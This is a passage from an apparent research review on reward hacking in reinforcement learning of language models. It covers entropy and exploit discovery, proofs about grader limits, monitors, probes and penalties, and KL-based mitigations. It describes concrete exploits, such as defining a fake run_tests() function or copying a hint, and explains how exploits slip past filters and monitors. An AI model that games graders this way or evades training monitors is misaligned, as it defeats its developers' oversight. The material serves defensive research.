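Even a strong correlation between entropy and hacking wouldn't show which one causes the other. Low entropy can keep a policy from sampling an exploit. Zhong and colleagues calculate how likely a policy is to produce identical rollouts after fine-tuning on perfect examples. If the policy's divergence from the ideal policy is at most $\epsilon$ at each turn, all $G$ rollouts in a group follow the same path of $T$ turns with probability at least $e^{-GT\epsilon}$. With 16 rollouts, 10 turns and $\epsilon = 0.001$, at least 85 per cent of groups contain 16 copies of the same path. Such a policy would rarely find an exploit outside that path.

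But hacking can also lower entropy, because an exploit that spreads makes rollouts alike. Suppose a policy chooses between one fixed exploit, with probability $p$, and one fixed honest solution. The entropy of that choice is

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Share of rollouts with the exploit | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the choice | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

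Entropy rises as the exploit starts to spread, peaks when the exploit reaches half of the rollouts, and then falls. This happens whatever made the exploit spread, much as the reward variance peaked at takeoff in the keyword runs. Because the spreading exploit itself raises entropy, a developer who saw entropy rise just before onset could easily conclude, wrongly, that extra exploration had caused the hacking.

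How far entropy falls afterwards depends on the exploit. A stock phrase that replaces many different honest solutions removes a lot of variety. A fake test function may remove less, because the reward no longer depends on the accompanying solution, which the policy can keep writing in many ways. The two *Countdown-Code* models' different responses to temperature also suggest that models that have learned to hack can differ in how narrow their outputs have become.

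Other factors can affect both entropy and hacking. A higher learning rate speeds up both the loss of entropy and the spread of an exploit. Entropy also tends to fall over a run while hacking tends to rise, so the two can be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated. Learning to solve the task without an exploit changes entropy as well. In one of Verma's maths runs, a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 1.2 to 29.7 per cent in 20 steps while its entropy dipped and recovered.

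### Token entropy and variety of approach

The exploration that matters for exploits is variety in what the policy tries to do. Token entropy mostly measures something else. Let $\tau$ be a whole rollout and $A$ the approach it takes, such as a particular algorithm or a fake test function. The token entropies along a rollout add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole rollout, which splits into two parts:

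$$H(\tau)=H(A)+H(\tau\mid A)$$

Most of a program's entropy can come from variation within one approach, including variable names, comments and the order of statements. A 400-token program with an average token entropy of 0.3 nats has a total entropy of 120 nats, and an even choice between two approaches contributes only 0.69 of that. If the policy goes from an even split to using one approach 99 per cent of the time, the average token entropy drops by only 0.0016 nats. Slightly more varied comments would hide this drop.

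Rare exploits have even less effect on total entropy. If an exploit goes from one rollout in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the expected wait for it becomes ten times shorter, but the entropy of the rollout rises by only about 0.007, or less than 0.00002 per token.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe another problem with entropy bonuses in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, but at a typical point in a response fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million. An entropy bonus pushes hardest towards the rest, at every token. They argue that long reasoning instead needs large differences between solution paths and little uncertainty within each one.

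The researchers add a random seed number to half of the prompts and train the policy to be confident given the seed, while keeping some entropy on the ordinary prompts. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 45.0 to 49.1 per cent for one 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 41.2 to 41.4 per cent for another. The method supports the distinction between the two kinds of variety, but the researchers did not test it on a flawed grader.

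Entropy bonuses are also difficult to control. In *Magistral*, the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues (2025) found that with the same bonus coefficient, entropy fell on maths problems but rose too much on a mix of maths and code. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better. Hu and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.05 was enough to destabilise training. A policy can also exploit a reward for entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used token entropy as a reward in code training, and the policy collapsed into short responses at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

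Varied rewards aren't a reliable sign of varied approaches either. Zhong and colleagues use the gap between the largest and smallest advantage in a group as a sign of diversity. With pass/fail rewards, that gap is $G/\sqrt{K(G-K)}$, which is smallest when half the group passes and largest when only one rollout passes or only one fails. A wide gap therefore indicates lopsided results, whatever approaches the rollouts take.

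A more direct measure would sort rollouts by approach and estimate the chance that two rollouts from the same group take the same approach. A group of 16 contains 120 pairs. For agents, counting actions may be an easier alternative. In four of Verma's later runs, the number of turns per episode rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward collapsed. Those runs failed for reasons other than hacking, so the 15-step lead may not apply to hacking.

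### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment would have to control entropy from outside, so that hacking can't determine it. Researchers could start every run from the same policy, with the same loophole, problems and number of rollouts, and change only the sampling temperature, for example to 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. Temperature also affects how often the policy writes working code, and an exploit spreads faster when fewer honest solutions pass. Three sets of runs at each temperature would help separate these effects:

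- With the loophole open, the runs would show when hacking takes over.
- With the loophole closed, they would show how temperature changes honest solving, and how entropy behaves without hacking.
- With the loophole open but every answer that defines its own test function left out of the updates, they would show how often the policy finds the exploit when training never reinforces it.

In the third set, hacking couldn't affect entropy. This set would need to exclude both successful hacks and correct answers that include their own test function, because *Steering RL Training* found that policies increasingly wrote such functions even when a perfect detector excluded the hacks.

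The exploit would also have to be rare enough for exploration to matter. Qwen3-4B should first attempt the `run_tests()` exploit after about five steps on average, so higher entropy could hardly shorten the wait. At the same 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that appeared once in 20,000 rollouts would take about 78 steps.

Researchers should measure onset in rollouts as well as steps, so that they can compare the effect of temperature with the effect of larger groups. They should also measure it in tokens, because responses may get longer at higher temperatures. If a run never reaches onset, the analysis should treat its onset as unknown but later than the last step, instead of recording the last step as the onset, as Deng and colleagues did.

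The experiment would need many seeds. Deng and colleagues found an average gap of 23.5 per cent between groups of five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 39 per cent of the typical onset if onsets are roughly normally distributed. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent difference between two temperatures would then require about 38 runs at each temperature, or about ten for a 50 per cent difference.

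One set of runs, with 38 at each of three temperatures, would take about 5,600 A100 hours for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 49 hours per run, and about 1,500 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A first step that needs less compute would be to use the step-by-step records that Deng and colleagues plan to release, and check whether the variety of approaches before the onset of hacking predicts when hacking takes over. This could show only a correlation, but it would help researchers choose a good measure of variety before running new training.

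If higher temperatures made the policy find the exploit sooner in the third set but didn't change when hacking began in the first, something other than discovery would be limiting hacking in that environment. If hacking began sooner in the first set but discovery time in the third stayed the same, the likely cause would be that fewer honest solutions were competing with the exploit. The second set would show whether higher temperatures had reduced the number of honest solutions.

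## Can exploration be steered towards intended solutions

Developers want exploration to find rare intended solutions without also finding rare exploits. A flawed grader gives both the same reward, so an exploration bonus computed from those rewards can't favor one over the other. Steering exploration towards intended solutions therefore requires a second source of information about which rollouts are correct. Ordering prompts to delay the onset of exploitation and matching problems to the model's ability help intended solutions compete with exploits, but they don't provide that information.

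### What the grader cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, turned this difficulty into a proof. They consider a pass/fail grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and they call an accepted wrong answer a hack. Their training record includes every prompt, response and reward, as well as the policy's probabilities and gradients. The argument goes like this:

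1. Suppose a policy produces two kinds of accepted answer, X and Y, and that X is correct and Y is a hack.
2. Now suppose the opposite, that Y is correct and X is the hack. The grader accepts both kinds either way, so with the same random choices, training produces the same rollouts, rewards and updates.
3. A monitor that sees only the training record reaches the same conclusion in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.
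4. A method that adjusts training using only the record also makes the same adjustment in both cases. If it makes Y rarer and protects X, it removes hacks in one case and correct answers in the other.

Moya and colleagues define selective control as lowering the probability of hacks without lowering the probability of correct answers. They prove that no method can guarantee selective control from the grader's verdicts alone, however long training runs. A method can still work on a particular task, and the proof doesn't cover methods that use outside knowledge. For example, a developer who knows that no honest answer needs to define `run_tests()` can use that fact to help distinguish hacks from correct answers.

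Without such knowledge, the more common kind of accepted answer tends to win. Moya and colleagues show this for a policy that chooses between one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. Under exact gradient ascent on the reward,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p_G-p_H)\,(p_H-p_G)$$

so the hack gains on the correct answer whenever it is already more common. In a real network, the answers share parameters, and learning to give correct answers can also make hacks more or less likely. The starting mix still mattered in their small simulations. When hacks made up 10 per cent of accepted answers at the start, correctness improved throughout. At 30 per cent it improved and then declined, and at 50 per cent it declined from the beginning.

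#### A run in which reward rose and correctness fell

They then tested the 0.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight rollouts per prompt.

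Acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent and correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent, with changes in the same direction in all five seeds. The fine-tuned model already copied the hint in 39 per cent of answers, so it did not have to discover the exploit. The experiment shows that an exploit already more common than the solution can displace it, as the equation predicts.

#### Adding audits

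Moya and colleagues then supplied the missing information by auditing some accepted answers to find out which were really correct. Their method estimates which change to the weights would make hacks more likely, and pushes the weights the opposite way. Before pushing, it removes the part of the change that would affect overall acceptance, so that the probability hacks lose goes to correct answers.

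Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2 per cent when a quarter were, which took 72 audits per run instead of about 293. A simpler version that skipped the removal step did about as well in the end (98.4 and 96.1 per cent) but improved more slowly under full auditing.

Audits would help less with a rare exploit. Suppose the exploit appears in one of every 10,000 rollouts, and the developer audits a quarter of accepted answers. At 256 rollouts per step, the exploit first appears after about 39 steps on average, but an audit first catches it after about 156. By then, it has earned reward unnoticed about three times. Audits catch the exploit more often as it spreads, so they may be better at stopping it from taking over the policy than at preventing its discovery.

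### Extra credit for rare successes

Some methods do aim exploration at success instead of at variety in general. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, start from a problem with entropy bonuses. For a prompt on which a response $Y$ passes with probability $p$, the entropy of the responses splits into three parts:

$$H(Y) = H_b(p) + p\,H(Y\mid\text{pass}) + (1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{fail})$$

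$H_b(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the response passes. The other terms measure variety among passing and failing responses, so an entropy bonus can raise the total just by producing more kinds of failure. In one test, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with an entropy bonus solved one of 64 puzzles about combining coins, while one trained with plain GRPO solved all 64.

Their method, ExPPO, adjusts each rollout's advantage according to how unusual the rollout is and how often its group passes. It works in four steps:

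1. It measures how surprising rollout $i$ is to the policy, as the average negative log-probability of its tokens.
2. It compares this with the rest of the group. The score $u_i$ is the hyperbolic tangent of the number of standard deviations above or below the group's mean, so it lies between −1 and 1.
3. It computes a weight $g_i$ from the group's pass rate $\rho$. The weight is $1-\rho$ for unusual rollouts and $\rho$ for common ones.
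4. It changes the advantage to $A_i + \lambda\,|A_i|\,g_i\,u_i$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and rescales the group so that its total credit stays about the same.

On prompts the policy seldom solves, the adjustment gives unusual successes extra credit and unusual failures a milder penalty. On prompts the policy usually solves, it gives common successes less credit and common failures a harsher penalty. It never changes the sign of an advantage, so the grader still determines which rollouts training rewards.

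Jin and colleagues report that ExPPO outperformed several alternatives. After 900 training steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ExPPO solved an average of 46.1 per cent of problems on four maths and science tests at least once in several attempts, compared with 38.1 per cent for GRPO and 44.9 per cent for the untrained model. These figures come from one trained model per method, sampled three times. On the coin puzzles, the model trained with ExPPO found an average of 4.2 different correct answers per puzzle in 128 attempts, against 1.75 with GRPO. A smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, also solved more maths and science problems when trained with ExPPO than with three close competitors, across three training runs each.

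#### ExPPO with a flawed grader

These experiments had no planted loophole, so we can only infer from ExPPO's formulas how it would treat one. ExPPO counts anything that passes the grader as a success, including an exploit, and it should give the exploit extra credit if it is unusual.

In a group of 16 where one exploit passes and 15 equally surprising honest attempts fail, rescaling with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the exploit's advantage from 3.87 to 4.59. If eight of the honest attempts also pass, the exploit gets 31 per cent more credit than each of them. ExPPO would therefore speed up the exploit's spread, though not by a large factor.

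The same formulas favour the intended solution once exploits are common. If a group has 14 exploits, one unusual honest solution and one failure, the solution gets 17 per cent more credit than each exploit, but the exploits together still get 12 times as much as the solution. If all 16 rollouts pass, every advantage is zero and ExPPO has nothing to adjust. ExPPO therefore favours the rarer behaviour, as other kinds of exploration do, and is unlikely to restore the intended solution once exploits dominate.

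ExPPO may also miss some exploits because it averages surprise over tokens. In a 400-token program, a single choice with a probability of one in 10,000 raises the average by only about 0.02 nats, and ordinary differences in wording could easily change it more. ExPPO's effect on an exploit that depends on one such choice would then be close to random, whereas an exploit written in strange code would get the full bonus.

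### Penalising or dropping suspicious rollouts

A monitor is a detector that flags likely exploits during training, and it can supply information the grader lacks. *Steering RL Training* compared two uses of a monitor in the `run_tests()` environment. A penalty subtracts points from a flagged rollout's reward. Screening leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. The researchers trained three models per setting and tried three kinds of monitor:

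- A perfect monitor, which uses the real tests. The researchers also made it err on purpose to simulate less accurate monitors.
- A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained it on examples of hacking from models that had already learned to hack.
- A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each prompt and response.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Penalty | Screening |
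|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | about 80% with the penalty | 0% hacking | one of three runs hacked |
| Judge | about 50% | protected against hacking | two of three runs hacked |

Models trained with the perfect monitor solved more held-out problems than models trained in an environment without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. The judge reduced learning noticeably compared with the other two monitors. Models trained with more accurate monitors tended to solve more problems, and at equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more than those trained with the penalty. Choosing between the two methods therefore means weighing the slightly better learning from screening against the better protection from the penalty.

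A monitor's accuracy alone didn't predict how well the penalty prevented hacking. A perfect monitor degraded to 90 per cent accuracy allowed 15 per cent hacking on average, because one of the three runs hacked. The probe was 80 per cent accurate and allowed none. Accuracy counts both missed hacks and false alarms, but an exploit earns reward only when the monitor misses it. The judge was wrong about half the time but still caught 85 to 95 per cent of hacks. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that comes before hacking. With three runs per setting, chance could also explain some of the difference.

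#### How large a penalty has to be

The run that failed with the 90 per cent accurate monitor did so because hacking still earned more on average than a wrong answer, so training reinforced it. A successful hack earned 3.5, a wrong answer earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. The monitor caught nine in ten hacks, reducing their reward to 0.5, so the average reward for hacking was 0.8.

More generally, suppose the monitor catches a share $d$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other answers, and the penalty is $P$. Hacking pays less than a wrong answer on average only if

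$$3.5 - dP < 0.5 - fP, \quad\text{that is}\quad (d-f)\,P > 3$$

A penalty of 3 never meets this condition, because even with a perfect monitor a hack would earn as much as a wrong answer. With $d=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the penalty has to exceed 3.75. The researchers suggest 4, which would give average rewards of −0.1 for hacks, 0.1 for wrong answers and 3.1 for correct ones. However, a correct solution flagged by mistake would earn −0.5, less than most wrong answers. Larger penalties work with weaker monitors but further reduce the reward for correct solutions that are wrongly flagged.

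#### Why a filter delays discovery

Suppose a policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts, and a filter drops 90 per cent of exploits before each update. An exploit then reaches an update only once in 100,000 rollouts. At 256 rollouts per step, the first exploit reaches an update after about 390 steps on average, instead of about 39. A 400-step run still has a 64 per cent chance of at least one exploit reaching an update, and in a run with as many rollouts as R1-Zero's, about 53 would.

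The filter delays the exploit much less when the exploit starts out more common. At Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09 per cent, the filter lengthens the wait for an exploit from about 4 steps to about 43, assuming every attempt would succeed. Most runs in this environment last 200 steps or more, so an exploit would almost certainly get past the filter.

The filter also slows the spread of the exploit without stopping it. When half of the rollouts are exploits, about 0.8 exploits per group of 16 still get past the filter and into the update on average. If no honest answer in the group succeeds, an exploit that gets through receives a large advantage. The tenfold figure assumes that the filter misses exploits at random. If it always catches nine equally common variants and always misses a tenth, the wait for the first exploit to get through is just as long, but the tenth variant then spreads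 as though there were no filter.

The judge's results are consistent with this. It caught about as many hacks as the filter in the example, and two of the three screened runs still hacked. Its many false alarms probably made this worse by removing honest answers that would have competed with the exploit. The researchers saw this in runs where the monitor screened out most rollouts, so the few hacks it missed had more influence over each update.

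A penalty can do more than delay hacking, because each exploit it catches can push the policy away from it if the penalty is large enough. Across all monitors, four screened runs ended with more than 20 per cent hacking, compared with one penalised run. However, Wong and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can also teach a policy to evade it.

#### Asking for the exploit

*Steering RL Training* also tested inoculation prompting. During training, developers use a system prompt that tells the model to do something they don't want, such as pass the tests by any means, and they remove the prompt afterwards. They hope the model learns to hack only when asked. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that made the untrained model hack more, so the method is meant to limit where hacking appears rather than to delay its discovery.

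The prompting worked unreliably. Models from some runs hacked little once the prompt was removed, while models from others had learned to hack almost completely. The most protective prompt, which also described the loophole, reduced coding performance the most.

### Using the model's own representation of a shortcut

Wu and Tang based a training method, Advantage Modification, on the shortcut direction from their study of activations. They computed this direction in activation space from 60 of their sentence pairs, and a rollout's shortcut score measures how far its activations point that way. The method lowers the reward of rollouts with high scores before GRPO computes the advantages.

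Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's score exceeds its group's mean. If $z$ is positive, the method changes the reward $r$ in one of two ways:

$$\text{additive: } r' = r-\alpha z \qquad\qquad \text{multiplicative: } r' = r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Rollouts with below-average scores keep their full reward. Wu and Tang describe reading the activations at the prompt's last token, but every rollout in a group shares the prompt. The scores could not then differ within a group, so the method presumably reads the responses.

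They compared both versions, with $\alpha = 2$, against suppressing the shortcut direction while the model generates its rollouts.

| Training with the loophole | Phi: hack rate | Phi: problems solved | Llama: hack rate | Llama: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppression during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
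| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

When trained without the loophole, Phi solved 15.2 per cent of problems and Llama 6.8 per cent, so the multiplicative version recovered most of the lost ability. It also did not noticeably harm models trained without the loophole.

With Phi, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut the hack rate of the multiplicative version from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent. This is because $\sigma(z)$ is above one half for any positive $z$, so at $\alpha = 2$ every rollout with an above-average score gets a negative reward. The reward for a hack that scores one standard deviation above the mean drops from 3.5 to −1.6. At $\alpha = 1$, the same hack still earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer. Its score would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean before it earned less. At $\alpha = 2$, the additive version reduces the hack's reward to 1.5,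 and subtracts the same amount from a wrong answer with the same score.

One weakness of the method is that the score is relative. If every rollout in a group hacks, some must still score below the mean, and those keep the full 3.5. A correct solution with an above-average score also loses its reward. Wu and Tang chose $\alpha$ from Phi's results, so Llama's improvement is better evidence that the method carries over to other models. They also picked the shortcut direction because it followed the hack rate most closely, and measuring that rate required a way to recognise hacks, even though the sentence pairs mention no code.

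### Staying close to a trusted policy

A developer who can't recognise exploits may still have a policy that behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls this the base policy. It defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy reward correlates with the true reward for the base policy's behaviour, but optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward. To prevent this, the paper proposes a penalty for moving away from the base policy's occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state and what it does there. Earlier work compared only the probabilities of actions.

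In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw reports that the method outperformed the usual penalties and that the definition fitted five realistic environments, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. He also says that optimising the penalised objective provably increases the true reward, even though the true reward is never observed during training.

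This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, because Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy is informative about the base policy's behaviour, which provides the second source of information. Without that assumption, a penalty for leaving the reference policy limits how much the policy changes but doesn't ensure that the change is an improvement. Moya and colleagues give an example in which the policy has become more accurate than its reference and the penalty pulls it back towards making more errors.

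#### The cost in exploration

A penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference also keeps it away from solutions that the reference rarely produces. For a language model, the effect is easy to calculate with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If we ignore the parameters that prompts share, the policy with the best penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

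If an exploit and a solution earn the same reward, the penalty keeps their ratio the same as in the reference policy. It affects only how much more common both become relative to failures. In the `run_tests()` environment, a pass earns 3 points more than a failure, so exploits and solutions both become about 400 times as likely relative to failures at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 160,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.25$.

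The table shows the result for an exploit that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 rollouts.

| How often the reference solves the prompt | $\beta$ | Solutions after training | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.25 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 0.25 | 0.9% | 93% |

Either setting works well on the easier prompt. On the harder one, the stronger penalty holds the exploit to 4 per cent, but the policy learns almost nothing. The weaker penalty lets the exploit take over. Developers usually want exploration for these hard prompts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Unless the reference policy is already good, staying close to it limits performance, and loosening the penalty allows exploitation.

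In practice, the penalty may also be weaker than in this calculation. DeepSeek's researchers kept replacing the reference with the latest policy, so the new reference would include any exploit that had begun to spread.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether any strength of penalty could work in four gridworlds. The test compares a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the flawed reward and a policy trained on the true reward. Let $J_S$, $J_H$ and $J_T$ be their observed rewards, and let $D_H$ and $D_T$ be the distances of the last two from the safe policy. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the policy trained on the true reward ranks first only if it beats both of the others:

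$$J_T-\lambda D_T > J_S \quad\text{and}\quad J_T-\lambda D_T > J_H-\lambda D_H$$

Suppose the observed rewards are 20 for the safe policy, 30 for the intended one and 50 for the exploit, and the intended policy is 2 units away from the safe one. Then $\lambda$ has to be below 5 for the intended policy to score higher than the safe one after the penalty. If the exploit is 10 units away from the safe policy, $\lambda$ also has to be above 2.5 for the intended policy to beat the exploit, so a range of values works. If the exploit is only 3 units away, $\lambda$ has to be above 20, and no value works. Many of the gridworld cases had no suitable value. The penalty can separate an exploit from an improvement only when the exploit is much further from the safe policy, and an exploit that changes one line of a test function may not be far enough away.

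#### Restricting something other than the responses

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this drawback. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions in which training moves a model's weights changed much more in runs that ended in hacking than in clean runs. Their method allows only updates that lie within directions taken from a clean reference. On maths problems, this delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's ability. The extra information comes from the clean reference, which a developer has to obtain first. A solution that requires a direction outside the reference would presumably be harder to learn.

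*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty to the prompt tokens but not to the response, on the idea that hacking depends on a change in how the model represents the task. In three tasks, the penalty kept hack rates under 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under standard training, and the models solved at least as many problems correctly. Because it doesn't penalise unusual responses directly, it should restrict exploration less than an ordinary KL penalty. The proof by Moya and colleagues still applies, since the penalty uses no information about which answers are correct. Its success must therefore depend on something these tasks have in common, and a developer would need to test it again on a new kind of loophole.
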